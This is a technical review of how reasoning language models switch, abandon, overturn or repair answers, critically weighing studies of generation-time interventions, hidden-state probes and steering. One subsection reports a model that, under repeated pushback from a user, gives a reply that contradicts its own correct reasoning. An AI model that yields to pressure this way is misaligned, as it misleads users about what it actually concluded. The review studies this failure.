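| Starting budget | Repairs | Overturnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 142 | 31 |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 |

Each window contains all the later ones, so the numbers in both columns should fall going down the table, but the overturnings increase. The last window starts and ends at 16,000 tokens and should be empty, yet it contains 94 changes.

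The size of the counts is also a problem. From 1,000 tokens onwards there are 111 more repairs than overturnings, but with 60 problems and one fixed answer per problem at each budget, the net gain can't exceed 60. Reported accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.9% between the smallest and largest budgets, a gain of about 16 problems. Perhaps the overturnings column counts changes up to each budget instead of from it, which would explain why it rises but still leave a net gain of at least 59 problems.

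The reported fall in accuracy at the end, from 55.8% at 12,000 tokens to 54.9% at 16,000, also gives little independent support because it amounts to about half a problem out of 60. The crossover at 7,000 tokens should not count as evidence until someone publishes corrected counts.

### Why written answers show fewer losses

Forced answers suggest that Qwen3 lost a right answer on 22% to 33% of questions. The earlier estimate, based on written candidates, was that Qwen3-8B overturned about 1.5% of the right answers it reconsidered. Both figures could be accurate because they measure different events as shares of different totals.

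Part of the gap comes from different denominators. The 1.5% is a rate per reflection, but the same overturnings affect at most 4.7% of Qwen3-8B's traces. Comparing that figure with a rate per question is fairer, and it reduces the gap on AIME 2025 from about twentyfold to about sevenfold.

Differences in tests and models explain some of the rest. The 4.7% includes many traces on easier problems. On AIME 2025, the version of Qwen3 that Caldarella and colleagues tested was wrong 41.7% of the time, while the Qwen3-8B that Kang and colleagues tested ended wrong in 29% of its traces. Harmful overthinking requires a wrong final answer, so its rate in the Qwen3-8B traces couldn't exceed 29%, however it was measured.

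The larger difference is that a model can overturn a written answer only after stating it, whereas a forced answer may be one that the model would never have given unprompted. There are also more opportunities to force an answer, since a typical AIME 2025 trace has three or four written candidates but hundreds of prefixes.

Forcing answers can also cause underthinking to be counted as harmful overthinking. In the second of the invented traces at the start, the model wrote 50 + 33, switched to listing the numbers and ended with a guess of 70. If someone had forced an answer just before the switch, the model might have subtracted the overlap and said 67. The trace would then count as harmful overthinking, although it contains no correct candidate answer that the model could have overturned. The actual failure was underthinking, because the model dropped a line that was about to succeed. The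 rate of harmful overthinking therefore mixes overturned answers, abandoned lines and lucky guesses, and the method cannot separate them.

The forced measure is stricter in one respect, because it counts a trace as harmful overthinking only if the final answer is wrong. If a model replaces the correct answer, 67, with 51 and later returns to 67, the trace doesn't count.

Written candidates are the closer measure of how often models argue themselves out of an answer they had reached, though they miss any answer the model never states. The forced rate is better read as a generous estimate of how often a right answer was within reach in a trace that ended wrong. Applying both methods to the same traces, with many forced answers at each prefix, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from luck and how much from right answers the model never wrote down.

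## Experiments that discourage switching during generation

Hard problems produce both more switches and more wrong answers, so counting switches can't show whether switching causes the errors. A more direct test is to change how often a model switches and see whether its accuracy changes on the same problems. Several groups have done this without retraining the model, by intervening during generation.

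### A penalty on switching words

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "underthinking", lowered the scores of words that signal a switch, such as "alternatively". If z is a token's normal score at position t, its new score is

z′ = z − α, if the token is a switching word and t < Ψ + β

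z′ = z, otherwise

Here Ψ is the position where the current thought began, α is the strength of the penalty and β is the number of tokens it lasts. The penalty restarts with each new thought.

They chose the settings by testing QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. Accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8% across the combinations they list, and was highest with α = 3 and β = 600. They then used these values for every model and test.

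Subtracting 3 from a word's score divides its odds by about 20. A 50% chance of writing "alternatively" falls to about 5%, but a 95% chance falls only to about 49%. The model can therefore still switch early when a switching word is very likely, and after 600 tokens the penalty no longer applies. Without the penalty, QwQ-32B-Preview's switching words were about 460 tokens apart on AIME 2024, so the window covers most of a typical thought.

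| Model and test | Accuracy | With penalty | Switching words per response | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500 level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 | 5.7 |

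Accuracy rose in all five cases, but only the first gain is large. Each AIME figure averages 32 responses to each of 30 problems, and chance in sampling can easily produce a difference of a point or two between such averages. DeepSeek-R1's gain amounts to about 10 responses out of 960. Sampling more responses can't make up for the small number of problems. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so even QwQ-32B-Preview's gain of 5.8 points equals fewer than two problems.

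Accuracy didn't rise most where the penalty reduced switching most. The largest gain came on AIME 2024, where the penalty removed only 14% of QwQ-32B-Preview's switching words. On GPQA it removed 59% of DeepSeek-R1's and 65% of QwQ-32B-Preview's, with gains of 1.0 and 1.5 points. A few of the switches on AIME may have been especially harmful, or part of the gain there may be luck.

Some evidence suggests that the gain for QwQ-32B-Preview is real. With the penalty, the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 62.7% to 74.0%, so the penalty helped it solve problems it had almost always failed. Its majority-vote accuracy over 16 attempts rose from 44.6% to 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, with or without the penalty.

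Wang and colleagues also report that the penalty reduced underthinking, with QwQ-32B-Preview's weighted underthinking score on AIME 2024 falling from 40.6 to 35.8. But this score falls automatically when accuracy rises. Averaged over wrong responses only, the score was about 66 without the penalty and 64 with it, so the responses that were still wrong contained almost as much underthinking.

A simpler approach is to ask the model to persist. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.4% on AIME 2024 with a prompt that included the instruction "Try to complete every idea you think of and don't give up halfway", compared with 73.8% without the prompt. Its switching words fell only from 13.8 to 12.0 per response. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have worked against persistence. Because the prompt barely changed the model's behaviour, the result is weak evidence about whether persisting would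 help.

### Returning the model to a line it dropped

The penalty applies to every early switch, whether or not the line is worth continuing. Zhang and colleagues designed SmartSwitch to be more selective. It works as follows:

1. A program watches the text for phrases such as "Alternatively" or "Let me try another method".
2. When one appears, a process reward model scores the thought that came before it. Thoughts longer than 200 tokens are first split at paragraph breaks, and the score of the last piece counts.
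3. If the score is above 0.7, the program deletes the switch and returns to the end of the dropped thought.
4. It inserts a prompt that begins, "Wait, this seems like a promising idea. Let's dive deeper", and the model continues from there.
5. If the score is lower, the model continues with its new thought.

SmartSwitch intervenes at most three times per problem. In one example, QwQ-32B had to find the sizes of several arcs of a circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides. Without SmartSwitch, it considered a useful theorem about that circle, moved on, and gave a wrong answer after 126 thoughts and 31,812 tokens. With SmartSwitch, the dropped thought scored 0.711, the program sent the model back to it, and the model reached the right answer in 22,580 tokens.

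The reported gains are much larger than those from the penalty:

| Model | AIME 2024: alone | With SmartSwitch | AIME 2025: alone | With SmartSwitch | MATH-500: alone | With SmartSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 36.7% | 83.9% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 66.7% | 30.0% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% | 76.7% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
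| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 86.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 95.0% | 97.0% |

#### One run or thirty-two?

Zhang and colleagues say every score is an average over 32 responses per problem. Yet all ten SmartSwitch scores on the AIME sets correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, for example, the scores correspond to 12, 20, 23, 23 and 26 problems.

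An average over 32 separate runs would rarely be a whole number of thirtieths. With 960 responses, that happens only if the number of correct responses is a multiple of 32, which would be about one time in 32, so ten such scores in a row can't be a coincidence. One possible explanation is the "fixed random seed" that the paper's appendix mentions for the 32 generations. If every generation used the same seed, all 32 responses to a problem would be identical, and the average would equal the score of a single run.

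The scores for the models alone follow a different pattern, since all of them are multiples of 1/30 on AIME 2025 but none are on AIME 2024. This may be because Zhang and colleagues copied the AIME 2024 baselines from the model makers' published results and ran the AIME 2025 ones themselves, but they don't say so, and the scores alone can't confirm it.

Other groups measured lower baselines for two of the models on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues got 61.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, against 72.6% in the SmartSwitch experiments, and the NOWAIT group, whose method is described below, got 73.3% for QwQ-32B, against 79.5%. Prompts and settings vary between groups, so these differences don't show that the SmartSwitch baselines are wrong. But if the baselines came from a different set-up than the SmartSwitch runs, the gains are not a like-for-like comparison and could be too small as easily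 as too large.

#### A threshold that works only at 0.70

Zhang and colleagues also varied the score above which the program intervenes. These are the results on AIME 2024 for the four sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and for QwQ-32B:

| Threshold | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
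| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

The main results use a threshold of 0.70. At the other three thresholds, ten of the fifteen scores are below what the model scores on its own, and the remaining five are at most 1.1 points above it. If the researchers picked 0.70 because it did best on AIME 2024, the gains on that test are inflated.

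The process reward model may give most promising thoughts nearly the same score, which would partly explain the sensitivity. The five scores printed in the paper's first two worked examples all lie between 0.705 and 0.712. Raising the threshold to 0.71 would cancel three of those five interventions. Lowering it would let in weaker thoughts, which could use up the three allowed interventions early.

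Chance alone isn't a good explanation either. If all four thresholds worked equally well, the same one would be best for all five models only about once in 256 times. But the 7B model solved seven fewer of the 30 problems when the threshold moved by 0.01 in either direction, which is hard to believe as a real effect. The runs at 0.70 may have differed from the others in some way the paper doesn't mention.

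Gains were smaller on the larger test sets. They were 0.6 to 2.0 points on MATH-500, or 3 to 10 problems, and 1.6 to 4.7 points on 385 problems from China's college entrance exam. The AIME 2025 gains were 10 to 23 points, but each probably comes from a single run of 30 problems.

#### Who decides that a line is promising

SmartSwitch uses a process reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply judgement that the reasoning model lacks. The reward model is nearly five times as large as the smallest reasoning model it supervises. The inserted prompt also passes on the reward model's assessment that the idea looks promising. Because the reasoning model gets this outside guidance, an improvement doesn't show that it would do better if it simply switched less.

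Zhang and colleagues tested this by inserting the same prompt at every switch, up to the limit of three. The 1.5B model scored 18.9% on AIME 2025 with these prompts and 20.0% without them, so telling it to persist did not help without a judgement about when to persist.

The choice of judge also mattered. Three other process reward models, one with 72 billion parameters, gave scores between 21.1% and 24.8%, compared with 36.7% for the chosen judge. The chosen judge can read much longer traces, which may explain its advantage. But 36.7% is 11/30, while the other scores are not whole numbers of thirtieths, so the comparison may be between a single run and averages over several runs.

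### Banning the words altogether

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced a blunter method, NOWAIT, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected 17 frequent words that mark a new step, including "wait", "alternatively", "but", "check", "verify" and "maybe". NOWAIT finds every token that contains one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh", and gives it such a low score that the model almost never writes it.

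Unlike the switching penalty, the ban lasts for the whole trace and covers words that introduce checks as well as switches, so it should also affect overturning and repair. In the earlier example about integers divisible by 2 or 3, a ban on "wait" might stop a model from subtracting the overlap twice and replacing 67 with 51. It might also stop a model that wrote 83 from noticing the overlap and correcting the answer to 67.

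For three large models, the ban made traces shorter and changed accuracy very little:

| Model | AIME 2024: accuracy | With ban | Tokens | AIME 2025: accuracy | With ban | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 73.3% | 71.3% | −16% | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.0% | 69.3% | −26% | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3% | 83.3% | −16% | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |

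Each AIME score averages five runs, 150 responses in total, so the largest change here is about five responses. Accuracy on the easier AMC rose by 4 to 6 points for the first two models.

The ban did more harm elsewhere. On image questions, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 7.3 points in all eight model-test pairs. Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's traces. Their accuracy fell by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025.

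Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that imitation makes models depend on these words, while reinforcement learning does not. But the only Qwen3 model they class as trained by reinforcement learning is also the largest, so size could explain the difference just as well as training. Smaller models may make more mistakes and so need to check more often.

The ban also didn't stop models from reviewing their work. On one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B still threw out a false solution and tested its answer in both of the original equations. The normal trace for the same problem derived essentially the same algebra five times. In this case the ban removed repetition, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflections only confirm the answer.

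### Shifting the model's internal state

Another way to discourage switching is to alter the model's internal calculations instead of its choice of words. Each of a model's layers (its successive stages of processing) computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used these states to push models towards carrying on with their work.

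They first had each model solve 1,000 mathematics problems, split the traces at paragraph breaks, and used key phrases to sort the pieces into three types. Execution pieces carry out a calculation, reflection pieces check earlier work, and transition pieces change approach. They then averaged the hidden states at the paragraph breaks and calculated a steering vector:

S = average state for execution − average state for reflection and transition

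During generation, they added S to the model's hidden state at one chosen layer at every paragraph break. This makes the model more likely to start another execution step.

Chen and colleagues also tried lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", but the models then wrote more checks and switches using other phrases, such as "let me double-check" or "another approach is". A fall in switching words can therefore overstate the fall in switching, which is a reason to be careful with the counts Wang and colleagues report for their penalty.

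SEAL's largest gain was on MATH-500, where it raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score from 67.0% to 78.0%. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely next token. When the model instead sampled among likely tokens, as users normally have it do, it scored 79.9% without SEAL and 81.6% with it, so the gain shrank from 11 points to 1.7. Greedy decoding can trap a small model in a loop, and Chen and colleagues note that SEAL helps models escape endless rechecking. Sampling probably breaks many of the same loops.

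With sampling, the gains on MATH-500 were 1.6 points for the 7B version and 1.4 for QwQ-32B. The gains on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were larger, at 2.6 to 6.6 points, even though the steering vector came from mathematics.

When Chen and colleagues steered the 7B model away from execution instead of toward it, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.8% to 65.0%, so the direction of steering matters. Steering more strongly toward execution further reduced checks and switches but did not always improve accuracy. The models seem to need some checking and some switching.

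### How the methods fared in another group's hands

Peng and colleagues ran the penalty, NOWAIT and SEAL as comparisons for SteadyThought, their own training method. They had an interest in showing that their method was better, but they tested all three rivals on the same models with the same limits. These are the results on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs:

| Model | Alone | Switching penalty | NOWAIT | SEAL |
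|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.3% |

Each figure is based on 240 responses, so differences of 3 or 4 points could be chance. The clearest result is the loss of accuracy under NOWAIT, which reached 11 points for the 14B model. This fits what Wang, Feng and colleagues found, since the three smaller models lost accuracy and Qwen3-32B again held steady.

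The penalty's effect was small and inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues had also tested it, and the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 31.3%. With the original three results, this makes eight comparisons by three groups on the same 30 problems. Seven show gains of 0.4 to 5.8 points, and one shows a loss of 3.8 points. The average gain is 1.7 points, or about half a problem.

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the penalty raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points, averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K and LiveCodeBench. The largest gain, for Qwen3-8B, came entirely from LiveCodeBench, where its accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.1%. Its average on the other three tests fell slightly. NOWAIT, SEAL and SteadyThought also raised this model's LiveCodeBench accuracy by 8 to 12 points, which suggests that its score without any intervention was unusually low.

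Across the four tests, NOWAIT shortened the average response by 18% to 42% and SEAL by 2% to 21%. The penalty changed the average length by about 1% at most, so the model used its tokens differently but used about as many.

Peng and colleagues tested the methods outside mathematics and code, on stories that require several steps of reasoning, commonsense questions and a medical exam. SEAL lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 72.8% to 35.5%. On the medical exam, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would give. This suggests that the steering disrupted the model's answers generally, since switching alone is unlikely to account for two-thirds of its medical accuracy. The penalty and NOWAIT changed the average by less than a point.

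#### Shorter traces and token limits

Part of any gain from discouraging switching may come from more responses finishing within the token limit, since a response that reaches the limit usually counts as wrong. Peng and colleagues set the limit at 14,336 tokens, and Qwen3-8B's responses on AIME 2024 averaged 10,895, so many of them probably hit it. Wang, Feng and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on AIME 2024 in their tests and 67.1% in Peng and colleagues', and the tighter limit probably explains much of the difference.

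Under a tight length limit, any method that shortens traces can raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. NOWAIT shortened traces the most and still lost accuracy on three of the four models on AIME 2024, so removing the words it targets may do more harm than is visible in the scores.

### Blocking good and bad switches together

These experiments can test whether switching causes wrong answers, which counting switches can't do. The same model attempts the same problems with and without the intervention, so problem difficulty can't explain a difference in results. The results for QwQ-32B-Preview are reasonable evidence that some of its switches on hard mathematics problems kept it from reaching the right answer.

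A change in accuracy still shows only the net effect of a penalty on switching. Suppose that in 100 attempts, a penalty prevents 10 harmful switches, so the model solves 10 problems it would have failed, but also prevents 8 useful switches, so it fails 8 problems it would have solved. Accuracy rises by 2 points, the same as if the penalty had prevented 2 harmful switches and no useful ones. A gain near zero, like DeepSeek-R1's, could mean either that early switching rarely affects the answer or that it often helps and often hurts.

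A penalty on "alternatively" also makes useful switches less likely. In the earlier example, a model that misread "divisible by 2 or 3" as "divisible by 6" had to change course. Peng and colleagues' models also sometimes recovered when they had to continue from a wrong first thought.

That set of wrong starts would be a good way to measure the harm from blocking justified switches, but Peng and colleagues report results on it only for the original models and the ones they trained. Accuracy combines this harm with the benefit of preventing premature switches. Running the penalty, NOWAIT and SEAL on the same wrong starts, and then on promising thoughts that the models had dropped, would give a separate estimate of each effect.

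## What probes of the model's internal states show

Penalising a word such as "alternatively" changes what a model writes, but it doesn't show whether the model had any internal sign that its current line was good. Any such sign should be in the model's hidden states. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from those states, here whether the current answer is right. They collect and label states from many traces, then train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest, without changing the reasoning model.

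### Predicting whether a candidate answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SmartSwitch, built such probes for six open-weight reasoning models (QwQ-32B and five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and merged the pieces until each contained a candidate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked each answer against the key. The probe predicted that mark from the final layer's hidden state at the end of the piece.

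The probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result was above 0.9, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME 2025, though that test had only 104 candidate answers from 25 problems. These are the scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B when a probe trained on one set of questions was tested on another. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

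| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier mathematics sets. On logic puzzles, the mathematics probes did little better than guessing, but even the probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67. On AIME, the transferred probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their confidence estimates were off by 25 to 31 points on average, compared with 10 for a probe trained on older AIME problems. These errors would matter to anyone using a fixed confidence threshold on a new kind of question.

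The probes look less impressive when measured by accuracy than by AUC. The probe for the Llama model classified 80% of MATH answers correctly. The published precision and recall imply that about 70% of those answers were correct, so labeling every answer correct would have scored about 70%.

#### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the Llama model's probe on MATH to end each trace at the first candidate answer whose score passed a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. At 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of candidates was about 5 points less accurate at similar token use.

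Dang and colleagues tried the same method on counting letters in words, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. At a threshold of 0.95, it shortened the average response by about a quarter, and accuracy barely changed (73.1% against 73.4%). At 0.85, it removed about two-thirds of the tokens, but accuracy fell to 69.3%. So the method also saves tokens on a second task, but the threshold that preserves accuracy has to be found again for each task.

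Stopping the model at answers the probe scored highly did not raise accuracy in either experiment. It should have if the model often overturned correct answers with high scores. Either such cases were rare, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection repeats the same answer, or the gains were offset by wrong answers that the model would have corrected if it had continued.

Probes can also predict which answer a model will give, whether or not it is right. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that probes on DeepSeek-R1 could often predict its final choice on multiple-choice questions well before the written reasoning ended, much as forced answers can. In other cases, the probe's confidence rose as the written reasoning progressed.

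### How much of the signal is difficulty

A probe could score well by recognising hard problems, without any information about the particular answer. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 95% of candidate answers right, and half are hard, with 45% right. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy gets an AUC of 0.80, close to the scores for the Llama model on GSM8K and MATH.

Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the influence of the problem's difficulty, as it does for counts of switches. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reported that a probe could predict a trace's outcome after just four tokens of reasoning, with an AUC of 0.84. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reproduced almost the same figure, 0.849, on traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. But when it compared attempts within each of 22 problems, with 256 attempts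 per problem, the probe did no better than chance.

That result concerns the early part of a trace. Zhang and colleagues probed at stated answers, where a probe has more information to use, but they pooled answers from different problems and don't report a comparison within the same problem. Differences in problem difficulty may therefore account for some or most of their AUC.

Other same-problem results are mixed. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) probed the end of complete traces. For three of four conventional models, wrong traces had clearly higher error scores than right traces on the same problem. For the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, right traces had slightly higher error scores. That difference was not significant, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces.

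*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies small models that pass text through the same layers several times. On one logic task, the probe's signal persisted among answers to the same question, but it looked about three times as useful when the baseline left out difficulty. When the test was repeated on another model, the probe scored the right answer higher in 57% of 102 same-question pairs, which is too few pairs to exclude chance.

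### A first guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer even though their hidden states may already mark it as right. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with the model's unwritten first guess, which they call "internal bias". When DeepSeek-R1 counted the letter R in "strawberry", it found three, then wrote that it had always thought there were two, and recounted several times before answering three.

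One experiment had three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, and compared these guesses with the answer each model gave after reasoning normally. Across letter counting, logic puzzles and AIME 2024, responses were 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the guesses were further from that answer.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer reasoning. Dang and colleagues reply that the models took about equally long to reach a first answer regardless of the gap's size, so the extra tokens came after that answer. This evidence is reasonable for the letter-counting task but weaker for AIME, because the gap is a difference between numbers, and a problem whose answer is 900 leaves more room for a large gap than one whose answer is 20.

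#### Two manipulations

They also ran intervention experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as it wrote its first answer. This shortened the text after that point by 31% to 53% across five test sets. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on harder tests, by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. However, deleting the question removes more than the guess. It also leaves the model with less to check its answer against, and the model may stop for that reason.

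In the other, more specific experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a plain statement about a word, such as how many Rs are in "strawberry", and then asked it about that word. They taught it a wrong count for 500 questions where its guesses had been close to its reasoned answers, and the right count for 500 where its guesses had been far off. The controls learned statements about other words.

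| What the model learned | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong counts for other words (control) | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| A wrong count for the word tested | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Right counts for other words (control) | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| The right count for the word tested | 412.1 | 76.6% |

Planting a wrong guess made responses 28% longer on average, and planting a right one made them 31% shorter. Lengths varied widely, but with 500 questions per group both differences are more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. The spread of lengths also tripled after the wrong guess, so some of the average increase probably comes from a minority of very long responses, with the typical one changing much less.

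#### When the guess is wrong and the reasoning is right

On this account, the model in this case should reach the right answer and then keep doubting it. Usually that only uses extra tokens, as with "strawberry". But every extra check is another chance to overturn the answer, and the 6-point accuracy loss after planting wrong guesses is consistent with that. The loss could also mean that the model repeated the false fact it had just learned, without ever having reasoned its way to the right count.

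Looking for a correct candidate in the trace before the wrong final answer could distinguish the two explanations of the loss. If the guess drives overturning, the wrong final answer should also match the guess more often than it matches other wrong answers. Dang and colleagues don't report either test. They followed 100 traces in which the guess was 2 and the right answer was 3, forcing an answer after each sentence. On average, the guess lost its influence after one step of reasoning, and where it was strong, it faded gradually. All 100 traces ended with the right answer, so they can't show how often the guess becomes the final answer.

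The same conflict can also lead to a repair, if the guess is right and the reasoning has slipped.

### Directions linked to reflection

SEAL's steering vector, described earlier, came from averaging hidden states over types of reasoning step. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, looked for directions without defining the types in advance. They trained a crosscoder, which breaks the hidden states of two models into a shared set of features, each with its own direction. Each pair consisted of an ordinary Qwen model and the version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

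Some features were specific to the reasoning version, including ones active where the model writes "wait" and reconsiders. Baek and Tegmark zeroed out features that were active around words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The scores of those words then dropped sharply in the reasoning models but hardly changed in the ordinary ones.

In two examples, adding a single feature's direction to the hidden states during generation changed how long the reasoning model reconsidered. Asked for 5 − 1, the model normally answered correctly after a few lines. With one direction added, it tried coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and expressed doubt throughout. It reached 4, abandoned that answer when it wrote that every method gave 1, then returned to 4. Adding a different direction, tied to concluding words such as "therefore", made the model finish a number-sequence problem without reconsidering.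 These are single examples with no accuracy figures, so they don't show whether less reconsidering would be better.

*ReflCtrl* (2025) adds a reflection direction only at the start of each new step, and reports up to 43.2% fewer reasoning tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering away from reflection lowered accuracy more than steering towards it raised accuracy. The results differ partly because removing redundant checks from a model that checks constantly does less harm than removing the only check from a model that rarely checks.

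*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that hidden states separate reflective from non-reflective passages even in a pretrained model that rarely reflects. Baek and Tegmark found features active around "wait" in ordinary models too, but removing them barely changed what those models wrote. So a pattern can be easy to detect in the hidden states and still have little influence on the output.

### A right trace and a wrong reply

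*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* describes a failure that occurs after the reasoning. The model answers a question and then faces eight rounds of pushback with no new evidence, such as "Are you sure?", appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. The paper examines the first round in which a right reply turned wrong and checks whether the trace still reached the right answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B's trace concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

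| Qwen3-32B | Questions that flipped | Trace still right at the flip | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency, reasoning on | 67 | 34 | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency, reasoning off | 179 | 23 | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning on | 40 | 20 | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning off | 82 | 12 | 14.6% |

The paper concludes that reasoning creates the gap between trace and reply, but counts calculated from its percentages support a weaker claim. With reasoning on, the model flipped less than half as often, and nearly all of that improvement came from a drop in flips where the trace was also wrong. Flips with a correct trace rose only from 23 to 34 and from 12 to 20. They make up half of the remaining flips largely because flips with a wrong trace became rarer.

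A reply that departs from its trace's conclusion is a different failure from overturning, which happens inside the trace. Discouraging switches inside the trace would not help, because the trace never switched. Regenerating the reply to match the trace's conclusion did more harm than good on MT-Consistency. Of the replies it changed or tried to change, it made 56% wrong and corrected 13%. When the user pushes back, the trace also contains the user's wrong suggestion, and the regenerated reply often adopted it.

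### Whether the model uses the signal

A probe shows that some calculation on a model's hidden states can predict correctness. Researchers use an answer key to find that calculation, and the model's later layers may do nothing like it. Zhang and colleagues observe that models keep reasoning after the probe is confident that an answer is correct, and infer that the models encode correctness but fail to use it efficiently. But models would also keep reasoning if they didn't use the signal at all.

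Attempts to act on the signal have mostly failed. Yuan and colleagues steered two conventional Qwen models away from the direction their probe linked to errors. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and it fell by 6 for the smaller model at the strongest setting. They also copied hidden states from correct traces into new attempts, and in one setting accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signal reflects errors without causing them. The failed copying is weak evidence for this, because an intervention that makes the output incoherent would lower accuracy whether or not the signal causes errors.

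Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch to solve number puzzles like the 24 Game. This allows a cleaner test because a program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable or the model must backtrack. Probes predicted the final outcome with an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace. None of the directions they built, including ones optimised directly for right answers, consistently improved the model's reasoning. A tiny model that learned from a search program's output may not resemble a large reasoning model.

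In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could read a reasoning model's decision to call an outside tool from its internal states before it wrote any reasoning. Steering those states along the direction used to read the decision changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test.

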